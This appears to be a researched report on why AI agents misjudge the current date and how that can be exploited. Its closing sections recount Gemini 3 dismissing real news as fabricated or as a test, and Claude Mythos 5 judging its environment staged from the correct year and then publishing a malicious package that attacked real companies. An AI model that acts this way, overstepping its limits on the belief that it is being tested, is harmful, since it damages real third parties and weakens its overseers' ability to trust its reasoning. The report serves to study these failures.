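# Mistaken beliefs about the current date as an exploitable weakness of AI agents

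## What does it mean for an AI agent to be wrong about the date?

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. It insisted that the year was 2024 and suggested that he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024 and it was offline at first, but it accepted the date and apologised once it could look things up.

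A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Its developer sets its internal numbers, called weights, by training it on a very large collection of text, and usually doesn't change them until the next release. The computation doesn't track the passage of time. If the text given to the model contains no date, its only information about the date comes from its weights, which are the same a year after release as on the first day.

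An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, and using what they return to choose the next call. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools and returns their output. The text the model reads usually begins with a system prompt, which the operator (the company or person deploying the agent) writes before the conversation starts and which often contains the date. A stated date is one that the system prompt or a tool gives the model as today's.

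The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. The deployment gap is the time between the cutoff and the moment of use. A model's "belief" about the date is shorthand for the date its answers and actions are based on, and implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

### Wrong date, stale knowledge, lost time

An AI agent can be wrong about the date in three different ways, which a hypothetical case helps to distinguish. An agent with a knowledge cutoff in January 2026 handles a firm's bills. The date is 14 December 2026, and a supplier's invoice dated 1 December offers a discount for payment by noon.

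An agent may be wrong about today's date. If it believes it is early 2026, an invoice with a later date will seem to come from the future, and the agent may set it aside as a mistake or a forgery. An agent that knows the date may still rely on stale knowledge, meaning facts that were true at its training cutoff but have since changed. For example, it may apply a tax rate that the government replaced in July. An agent may also know the date and the tax rate but misjudge how much time has passed during the task. It might start at nine, wait for a slow approval, and pay the invoice at one o'clock, believing it is still before noon.

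*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a coding session in which the model had the wrong date. When the model came across dates in 2025, it called them "far in the future" in its reasoning and attributed them to a fault in the user's system clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised, then wrote that April 2025 was only about a year away.

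Stale knowledge is harder to notice because the answer looks normal. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. That level became the European Union's biological limit in February 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model answered from older, laxer American standards without indicating that its information might be out of date. Telling it the correct date would not have given it the new limit.

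Lost time occurs because the model computes nothing between two tool calls. A wait of five hours leaves the same text as a wait of five seconds, unless the harness or the tool adds a time to its output. A correct date in the system prompt fixes the first error but does not correct the tax rate. It can even mislead the agent about how much time has passed, since it may still show when the task began.

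### From the clock to the prompt

A stated date usually reaches the model through a chain of five links, with different people in charge of each.

1. A time server sends out the time, which it takes from an atomic clock, a satellite receiver or another server. National laboratories, technology companies and volunteers run such servers. Whoever configures the computer chooses which one to ask, and most people keep the default.

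2. The operating system corrects its own clock from the reply. Under the usual protocol, the computer notes when it sent the request (t1) and when the answer came back (t4), and the server reports when it received the request (t2) and replied (t3). The computer then estimates its error as ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2, which is exact if the message took equally long in both directions. Anyone with administrator's rights can switch this off and set the clock by hand: the owner on a laptop, the customer or the cloud company on a rented machine.

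3. The harness reads the clock and turns the number into words. Its developer decides on the time zone, on whether to include the hour, and on how often to refresh the reading. A harness that reports universal time gives a New Yorker tomorrow's date from eight o'clock on a summer evening.

4. The words go into the system prompt, where the operator has the last say and may leave the date out, or type in one that never changes. Some developers make the date part of a model's standard prompt; Meta did so with Llama 3, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, point out.

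5. The model reads the line as tokens, like everything else in its prompt. How much weight it gives them depends on how its developer trained it.

The model receives only the date that comes out at the end of this chain. It can compare that date with other information in its input, but it cannot inspect the clock or the server directly, and a date made wrong by an error anywhere earlier in the chain looks the same as a correct one.

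Cost is probably one reason developers include the date but not the time in this line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's most capable model, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, or $1 per million for input that repeats text in the company's cache. Such caches generally match a prompt from its beginning, so a time given to the second near the top would break the match at every request. A date breaks it only once a day, which adds almost nothing to the cost. Without the time, an agent cannot tell whether noon has passed.

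### What to guess when nobody states the date

Many conversations don't include the date, for instance when a programmer's script sends the model a question and nothing else. The model can then easily mistake the end of its training data for the present. Developers need months after the data ends to train and test a model, and people then use it for months or years more. So every conversation with the public takes place after the cutoff, and most take place long after.

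Suppose the cutoff is January 2026, the release is in June 2026, and use is even over the following twelve months. The release comes five months after the cutoff and the average conversation six months after the release. That makes eleven months, so the average conversation takes place in December 2026. With C for the cutoff, R for the release and L for the length of service, the average deployment gap is

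(R − C) + L/2.

A model that assumes the current date is its training cutoff is wrong in every one of these conversations, by eleven months on average. A model that always guesses December 2026 is off by three months on average, which is the best a fixed guess can do. Counting from the middle of June, about 54% of the conversations fall in 2026 and 46% in 2027, so a model that says "it is 2026" without qualification is wrong nearly half the time. A sensible answer is that 2026 is more likely but 2027 is also possible.

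The numbers are close to real ones. According to Yesilyurt (2026), in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the end of Claude Fable 5's training data in January 2026, and the model came out on 9 June 2026. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, the model launched there on 8 September 2026, and Amazon promises not to withdraw it before 8 September 2027. The middle of that year is in early March 2027, a little over ten months after the cutoff. The gap is much longer for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Yesilyurt, citing Google's documentation, lists with a cutoff of January 2025 and a release in May 2026, sixteen months later. On the same assumption of even use over a year, the average conversation with it takes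 place twenty-two months after the cutoff.

The assumption that use is spread evenly over time is rough. The average gap is smaller if people move to a successor after three months, and larger if a company builds a model into its software and forgets about it. In either case, the gap is at least as large as it was at release. The model's training data cannot cover its own release, which came after the developer gathered the data, but it does cover earlier models, and their cutoffs and release dates are enough to suggest a gap of several months to a year or more.

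### Why a model may also put its cutoff too early

Models often misidentify when their training data ends, and their errors tend to be in the same direction. The discussion so far assumes that they identify this date correctly.

People keep writing about a month for years after it ends, in retrospectives, court records, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions. A developer who gathers training text in January 2026 therefore finds a lot about 2023 but little about November 2025. Because the last few months are so thinly covered, a model can easily mistake the point where coverage starts to drop for the end of its training data.

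Anthropic publishes two dates for this reason. In its *Models overview*, the training data cutoff covers the whole range of the data, while the reliable knowledge cutoff marks the point up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but the model's reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Anthropic's own pages can also give conflicting dates. Its help page lists August 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data, but the table that Yesilyurt compiled from Anthropic's documentation lists August 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and January 2026 as the training data cutoff.

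Different sources within one training set also end at different dates. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this using 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, with a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. The month whose versions have the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model has learned those versions best.

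For models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, the method gave an effective cutoff of March 2020, which matches the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. For RedPajama, it gave a cutoff around the middle of 2019, even though that collection includes a Wikipedia copy from 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. Common Crawl, the large public archive of web pages that most developers draw from, contains many old pages even in its newest editions. The filters meant to remove duplicates also miss copies that differ in trivial ways, such as a few blank spaces, so old versions of an article accumulate while the official recent copy appears once. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama dated from before 2023.

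A comparison within the Pile supports this account. Its makers deliberately included the same copy of Wikipedia three times, and when Cheng and colleagues tested a version of the Pythia model trained without those repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier. The lag persists in newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same measure to several of them and found that, across 13 models old and new, the effective cutoff fell an average of 2.71 years before the end of the training data. Perplexity on encyclopedia articles doesn't measure how a model would answer "when does your data end?", but it does show how much of a model's training text describes a world older than its official cutoff date.

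Pęzik and colleagues selected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week, whose answers nobody could have known in advance. A second model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched the sequence of scores for sudden drops. The researchers compared the dates of those drops with the developers' stated cutoffs and with the cutoff each model gave for itself.

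| Model | Cutoff according to the model | Cutoff according to the developer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | autumn 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 is an example of the thin tail. Its average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. These scores are somewhat noisy because a model can guess the winner of a tennis match correctly half the time, and a refusal to answer looks much like a lack of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 47% of the questions about the middle period.

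Models tend to place their own training cutoff too early. Of the 23 models that Pęzik and colleagues list with a developer-published cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same month and none gave a later one. A shortage of recent training data is unlikely to explain all of these errors. GPT-OSS-120B was off by almost three years, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained it to make cautious claims about its knowledge. Imitation is another possible cause, since the web is full of text in which chatbots give September 2021, the cutoff of OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5.

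An agent can place its training cutoff too early and also ignore the time between that cutoff and its use, and the two errors add up. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 as its training cutoff, and Anthropic released it in May 2025. If it had assumed it was still April 2024, it would have been thirteen months behind on the day of its release, and nineteen months behind on average if it was used evenly over the following year.

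## How does a language model work out what year it is?

Researchers have two ways to find out which year a model assumes when nobody states the date. They can ask it what year it is, or they can give it the start of a sentence that mentions a year and check whether it continues in the past tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford did both. They use "declarative current year" for the year a model gives when asked and "associative current year" for the year its verb tenses imply.

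A model acquires the two years at different stages of training, and telling it the date reliably changes only the declarative one. They look like a single belief in a finished assistant because both fall within about a year of the end of its training data.

The first stage, pre-training, trains a model on a huge collection of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives but isn't yet good at answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example requests paired with good answers. Further rounds of training usually follow.

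### The year in the verbs

The associative task uses the prompt "In {year} there", with a different year in the gap each time, and records how probable the model makes each of five next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for things to come. These five words took more than 90% of the probability, on average, in every model in the main test. The associative current year is the first year y for which

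P(past | y) < P(present or future | y).

Suppose that after "In 2022 there", a model puts 55% on the past forms and 40% on the others, and that after "In 2023 there", it puts 41% on the past forms and 53% on the others. Its associative year is then 2023.

Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the end of the pre-training data by an average of 0.85 years. It was exact for four models, a year or two early for eight, and a year late for one, so it tended to be early, as do models' own claims about their cutoffs. The Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues had been off by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but it also gave January 2029 as the current date for OLMo2-7B, a small open model whose data ended in December 2023.

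The same shift from past to present tense appeared with six other prompts, including "In the magic show in {year}, there magically", so the result doesn't depend on the wording of one prompt. It also appeared with twelve sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in {year}". For these, the researchers compared the probability of the whole sentence with that of its present-tense version.

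Facts are a much worse guide to the year than grammar. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried prompts that named an event without its date, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", and the OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even for events after their data ended. The researchers also asked about 18 recurring facts, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an outdated one 81% of the time. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) had already found this lag using 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on data up to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

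### How the tense gets into the weights

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could compare the models with the text they were trained on. They counted how often each tense followed the exact words "In {year} there", and how often a year and a tense appeared in the same sentence. They then applied the definition of the associative year to these counts.

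OLMo 2's pre-training has two stages, a large one on general text and a smaller one on more carefully chosen text. Exact-phrase counts implied a current year of 2020 for the general text and 2024 for the chosen text, while same-sentence counts implied 2017 and 2023. The models' associative year also rose between the stages, from 2021 to 2023 for the one-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 for the seven-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning then changed it little.

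To see how the model picks the tense, the researchers intervened in its computation. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers searched for a single direction in that space that carries the information about tense. They ran OLMo2-7B on one sentence with a year such as 1960 and on another with a year such as 2050. In the run on the second sentence, they replaced the position along that direction with the one from the first and changed nothing else. If the direction carries the tense, the model should now continue the sentence about 2050 with "was".

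They found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22 of the model. A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs where both years require the same tense. They found none in a copy of the model with random weights. In one control, though, the researchers took the number from a sum, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", and swapping it in still changed the tense more than 90% of the time in five early layers. Those layers seem to sort any number that looks like a year, and only later layers seem to depend on its use as a date.

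The direction encodes whether the year in the prompt is past, rather than a stored value such as "the current year is 2023", which the model could compare with any other year. Van Adrichem and colleagues liken the mechanism to the recall of facts, with "1960" bringing up "past" much as "France" brings up "Paris". If they are right, each year has its own label, so there may be no single entry in the model that a new date could overwrite.

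Other researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish past events from future ones using a model's internal numbers. Most of this work studies models that change their behaviour after a chosen date.

### The year a model gives when asked

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the declarative year with ten direct prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." They gave base models versions to continue, such as "Today, the year is". The declarative year is the average of the years in the model's most probable answers, rounded to a whole year.

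Before fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models gave inconsistent answers about the current year. After pre-training, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and it gave its chosen year a probability of about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%. The larger model also settled on 2023, which was the year the training data ended and the year that appeared most often in the fine-tuning examples.

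To separate these influences, the researchers fine-tuned the small model again on altered examples. In one version, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model still gave the same year for every prompt that produced one, but the year was 2021, with a probability of 19%. In eight other versions, they shifted the years in the examples by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The declarative year shifted too, matching the target in seven versions and missing it by one year in the eighth. So training on instruction-following leads the model to give a single year, and the years in the examples largely determine which one.

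The researchers looked for a common mechanism here too, with a cruder method. They switched off part of the computation at one token, five layers at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. Verb tense depended most on early layers at the year itself and late layers at the final token. For the declarative year, the tokens and layers that mattered most changed with the wording, for example between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:". The first token often mattered most even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to direct spare attention there. The test found no shared pathway, but it covered only four ways of asking in one model and doesn't show that none exists.

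Fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned about time in pre-training. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and Mikolov, 2024) tested models on 1,150 events from 2022 and 2023. Each event was written in 24 versions, one per month, in the form "It is {month} {year} and {event}". A model was right if it gave the version with the true month the highest probability, which a random guess would achieve about 4% of the time. Gemma 2 27B was right 31% of the time as a base model and 18% after instruction tuning. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 40% and 35%. An assistant can therefore answer more firmly than its base model about the current year while being worse at dating events.

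### What a stated date changes

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested the effect of a date in the system prompt. They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year, which the model gives when asked, matched the stated year in 94.6% of cases and was off by 0.45 years on average. The associative year, at which the model's verbs change tense, matched in six cases (1.7%). With 1988 in the prompt, the model answered 1988 but changed tense at 2022. With 2223, it answered 2223 but changed tense at 2023.

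A copy without that training accepted the stated year less often. Its declarative year was right in 50.7% of cases and off by 6.82 years on average, while its associative year was right in 1.4% of cases. A model apparently needs training on dated prompts before it uses the dates consistently, even to answer a direct question.

The 1.7% figure needs careful interpretation because nearly all the 351 years are ones that no honest operator would put in a prompt. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 throughout, so it could have matched at most twelve targets. It did move somewhat within that range, reaching 2029 when the prompt gave 2029 but only 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. The experiment shows that a prompt can't shift the model's use of tense to match a distant year. It is much weaker evidence about whether a prompt can shift it from 2024 to 2026, which is the kind of correction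 a deployed agent needs.

The researchers repeated the test on larger and newer models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, without training them further. The table gives the share of the 351 stated years that each model matched.

| Model | Declarative year matched | Associative year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
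| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The best associative result, 53.3% for Qwen 3.5 27B, is far above any result for OLMo2-1B. A prompt can therefore shift the tenses of some models over a wide range of years, even though it almost entirely failed to do so in the small model. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen 3.5 9B scored only 1.1%. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the associative year followed the prompt at least slightly more often than the declarative year did. This may be partly because the declarative year is an average over ten prompts, so a model that gives the stated year nine times and its own guess once can miss the target by several years.

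Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the associative year forward more successfully than back, though it hit the target in only one of the eight models. When Van Adrichem and colleagues moved the years back, to 1988, 2005 or 2008, the tenses still changed at 2020. When they moved them forward to 2029, 2041 and 2058, the tenses changed at 2029, 2040 and 2050. A shift of 200 years had no useful effect. A deployed model only ever needs its year moved forward, and the method did fairly well at that, although the researchers count the results as a failure to update the associative year.

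Weight editing was more precise. It computes a small change to a few layers that makes a model produce a chosen association, without retraining it on a large set of examples. An edit aimed at the sentence "The current year is" set the declarative year to the exact target in all eight cases but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. A broader edit, which changed the links between many years and their tenses, brought the associative year within six years of every target and matched five exactly, but left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. None of the methods moved both years reliably.

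Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions with the answers that were correct in 2022, choosing questions the model already had some chance of getting right. This raised its score on 2022 answers by up to 62% relative to the original model, even though the prompts contained no date. Training toward 2010 instead multiplied its score on 2010 answers by 2.8. The model had evidently learned facts from several periods, and fine-tuning changed which of them it used first. Adding "as of year" and the target year to the question also helped, but less.

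### Can a stated date make a model set aside what it knows?

A system prompt could change the date a model gives while its answers still draw on everything it has learned. Researchers have tested this by telling a model that its knowledge ends earlier than it does. They want to test forecasting on past events, which only works if the model can ignore the outcomes it already knows. In ordinary use, the stated date usually falls after the model's cutoff, so the model instead has to allow for things it hasn't learned.

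Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models that their memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that they must answer as if they had learned nothing later. They asked three kinds of question. The first was about facts that had changed, such as whether Greenland belongs to the European Economic Community, with the cutoff set at 1970. The second asked what a word meant at the time, such as "TikTok" in about 2010. The third and hardest kind depended on a later event that the question didn't mention. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the cutoff.

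Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the instruction worked for about 82.5% of the questions about facts and 70% of those about words, but only 19.2% of those with a hidden cause. The models could withhold a fact when the question was directly about it, but they usually didn't account for what else would be different without it.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 72% of the hidden-cause questions, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3 with the same prompt. This suggests that thinking longer helps a model act on a stated date, but later work suggests the opposite.

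Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used a filtered version of the same questions and a stricter measure, which required the right answer and not just a changed one. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on hidden causes from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff. Having the model first restate its cutoff in one short sentence raised success to 64.6%. The absolute numbers depend heavily on the choice of questions. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without the cutoff. When any changed answer counted, GPT-4o scored 56.7% on these questions with the prompt that had given it 14.4% in the original study.

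Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used a measure that is harder to satisfy by wording alone. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions and scored each probability p with the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Some questions had resolved before every model's cutoff and others after every cutoff. If a model told to act as if it knew nothing after 1 January 2023 did ignore later events, it should do equally badly on both sets.

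The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between them. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, where heavy news coverage may have a stronger effect on the models. Reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 versus 0.064), although 98.8% of their written reasoning did not mention anything after the stated cutoff.

Leaked knowledge is a better explanation than the later questions being harder. Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's didn't. Under the cutoff instruction, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), even though DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

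The findings on reasoning models can both be true. Gao and colleagues gave credit for choosing the answer that fits the earlier date, and a model can do that by working out the four-year Olympic cycle, even if it knows the real outcome. Li and colleagues checked whether knowing the outcome still improved the model's forecast. A model can keep to a stated date in everything it writes and still use later knowledge when it chooses a number.

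### From grammar to decisions

The Stanford experiments measure the verb a model uses after "there" and the year it gives when asked. They don't test actions that depend on the date, such as booking a flight, paying a bill or rejecting a document. So they don't establish that an agent with the right date in its prompt still acts as if it were the year its training data ended.

The associative year may also reflect habits of phrasing rather than a mistaken belief about the date. "In 2022 there was" is common in the training text and "In 2022 there will be" is increasingly rare, so a model may prefer "was" even when its prompt contains the correct date and it could use that date in a calculation. An agent can decide whether an invoice is overdue by subtracting one date from another, and its habitual choice of tense need not affect the result.

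An agent's later steps build on the plans it has already written. If it knows that it is December 2026 but writes that a tax change in July 2026 "will" take effect, it may go on to plan as if the change were still to come. An agent that holds two inconsistent dates could also accept a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens, but only if both dates influence which bets it accepts.

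A stated date can affect more than wording. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) compares economic forecasts by Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 under real and fake dates. For dates from May 2015 to November 2017, the forecasts of American interest rates, inflation and growth differed at the 5% significance level in 88 of 99 comparisons. Forecasts are closer to decisions than verb tenses are. But this is an effect of the date in the prompt, and it doesn't show what effect the associative year has when it differs from that date.

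The choice of models also limits the evidence. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran their training and editing experiments on a model with one billion parameters, far too small to be a useful agent, and the largest model in the prompting test had 27 billion. Measuring the associative year requires the probabilities a model assigns to particular next words, and Herel and colleagues note that the companies behind closed models restrict access to these probabilities.

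Researchers could test the link by editing the weights of an open model that is capable enough to use tools. They would give two copies the correct date and edit one so that its verb tenses also change at that date. Both copies would then do the same work with deadlines, renewals and recent documents. If the edited copy made fewer mistakes about time, and edits of the same size to unrelated facts made no difference, the researchers would have shown that the associative year affects conduct.

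## Why do models sometimes treat the real date as fictional?

Training data that ends in January 2026 still includes a good deal of text about December 2026, such as budget forecasts, sports calendars, release schedules and stories set in that month, but no news reports from it. If a user gives a model trained on this data a real report of an event in December 2026, the closest match in the data is fiction, because hardly anything else in it describes that month in the past tense.

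From there, a model can conclude that it is in a test. It takes the end of its training data for the present, so the report seems to come from the future. Since that is impossible, the model infers that someone made the report up. People who make up realistic documents for an AI model are mostly testing it, tricking it or asking it to play a part in a story. In any of these cases, the model may conclude that its actions won't affect anyone real. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it rather than using it for real.

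A date some months past a model's cutoff is hardly evidence that the model is being tested, because its final tests and its public use both come after the cutoff.

More evidence doesn't always correct the mistake, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, helps to explain why:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | genuine) / P(evidence | invented).

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the report is genuine. It then searches the web, and each result that confirms the report is 20 times as likely if the report is genuine as if someone invented it. The odds rise to about 1 to 50 after one result, 2 to 5 after two and 8 to 1 after three, so three results are enough to convince the model. But multiplying by 20 each time is only correct if the results are independent. If the model suspects that one person built its whole environment, it will expect all the search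 results to agree, so the second and third add almost nothing and the odds stay near 1 to 50 however much it reads. A correct date in the system prompt has the same problem, because whoever built the environment could have written that too.

### Gemini 3 in 2025 and 2026

Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3 followed this pattern. When he showed the model articles, images and encyclopedia entries from 2025, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed to small details in the thumbnails of image search results as signs of forgery. Digital Watch reported that the model was offline because Karpathy had forgotten to switch on its search tool. He also thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), other users responded with stories of trying to convince models of plain facts, such as who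 held political office.

Without a search tool, the model couldn't check the date, but it had the same doubts when it could. That November, a writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news and published parts of its reasoning. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model took this for a future date and treated the newsletter as fiction. It also doubted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, was real. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions that didn't mention these doubts, so a user could have seen them only by opening the reasoning.

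In February 2026, another user found the same doubts in answers that drew on both web search and a stated date. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but its reasoning had treated the search results as possible satire or a sign of an alternate reality because they were dated 2026, even though one came from a military website. For another question, it treated the stated date of 12 February 2026 as further evidence that someone was testing it. When asked about the year's most surprising events, it considered whether the system clock was wrong, the user wanted predictions, or it was in a special testing mode.

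The user said that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the problem mainly wasted time and tokens. These examples show that a model can still doubt a correct date in the prompt when search results support it, and that this evidence can even make the model more suspicious. Because people chose which examples to publish, the examples don't show how often the problem occurs.

### Where the suspicion might come from

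The simplest explanation is the training text, though it can't be the whole explanation. One reader of the newsletter writer's account argued that Gemini 3 goes wrong only when a prompt reveals a date in late 2025, because all its training text treated that date as the future. This fits the earlier behaviour of Gemini 2.5, which attributed dates in 2025 to an error in a user's system clock. But every model's training text contains only forecasts and fiction about the years after its cutoff, and many models still accept a later date. Three of the Qwen models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, for example, gave whatever year they were told as the current one.

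The newsletter writer instead blamed reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a model high scores on its training tasks. Google might have used so many test-like tasks that the model came to expect a test everywhere. If that expectation also raised its scores, nobody would have had much reason to remove it. As evidence, the writer reported that Gemini 3 estimated a 10% to 65% chance of being in an evaluation even during a casual coding task that required no web search. That would count against the explanation based on dates alone, unless the system prompt also contained the date.

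Others suggested that the model had trained on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Gemini 3 can reproduce a unique string of characters that one benchmark, BIG-bench, includes in its files so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. This is weak evidence that the model learned the tests, because the string also appears in ordinary web posts and Google filters its data by searching for the test questions, not the string. Even if the model had memorised the questions, that would explain why it recognised them but not why it would disbelieve a news story.

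Another suggestion was that Google had trained the model to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of a model. Such attacks often include strange claims about the model's situation, and a model that has learned to distrust those claims might also distrust a true but surprising date. Nobody offered evidence for or against this.

The first two explanations fit together. The training text would explain why the date looks wrong, and reinforcement learning would explain why the model concludes "this is a test" rather than the more ordinary possibility that its information is old. An experiment could separate them by giving the model two versions of the same newsletter, one with its real dates and one with all its dates and product names changed to ones from the training period. If the model were still suspicious of the second version, something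 other than the date would have to be the cause.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the year on the system clock

An agent with tools can act on the conclusion that its surroundings are fake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The runs used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

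One of the three models, Claude Mythos 5, decided to publish a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install code. Early in the run, it noted that on the real internet this would be an actual attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern for two reasons. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine. It also saw that the systems gave the year as 2026, and took this as proof that someone had staged the environment.

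The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which exposed login details that the model used to get further into that company's systems. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise, much as Gemini 3 had mistaken Karpathy's articles for forgeries.

The year 2026 was correct, and a model that allowed for the months since its training would not have found it odd. It would also have had reason to give the certificates less weight as evidence, since the certificate authorities in use change over time.

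The case is limited as evidence about mistaken dates. No attacker supplied the date, and nobody tried to profit from the model's error. The date was also only one of several reasons for the error. The prompt had stated that there was no internet, the exercise had begun in an actual simulation, and the certificates seemed to confirm it. Anthropic had also instructed the model to attack something and had run it without the safeguards in its released products.

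### Did the date cause the attack or excuse it?

In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had believed the registry was part of the simulation, and attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). Six weeks later, the company revised this explanation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that the model's reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, and that the July account relied too much on what the model had said about its own beliefs.

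The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. They showed each tool output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It attributed the output to a simulation in 72% of actions and didn't address the question in the rest.

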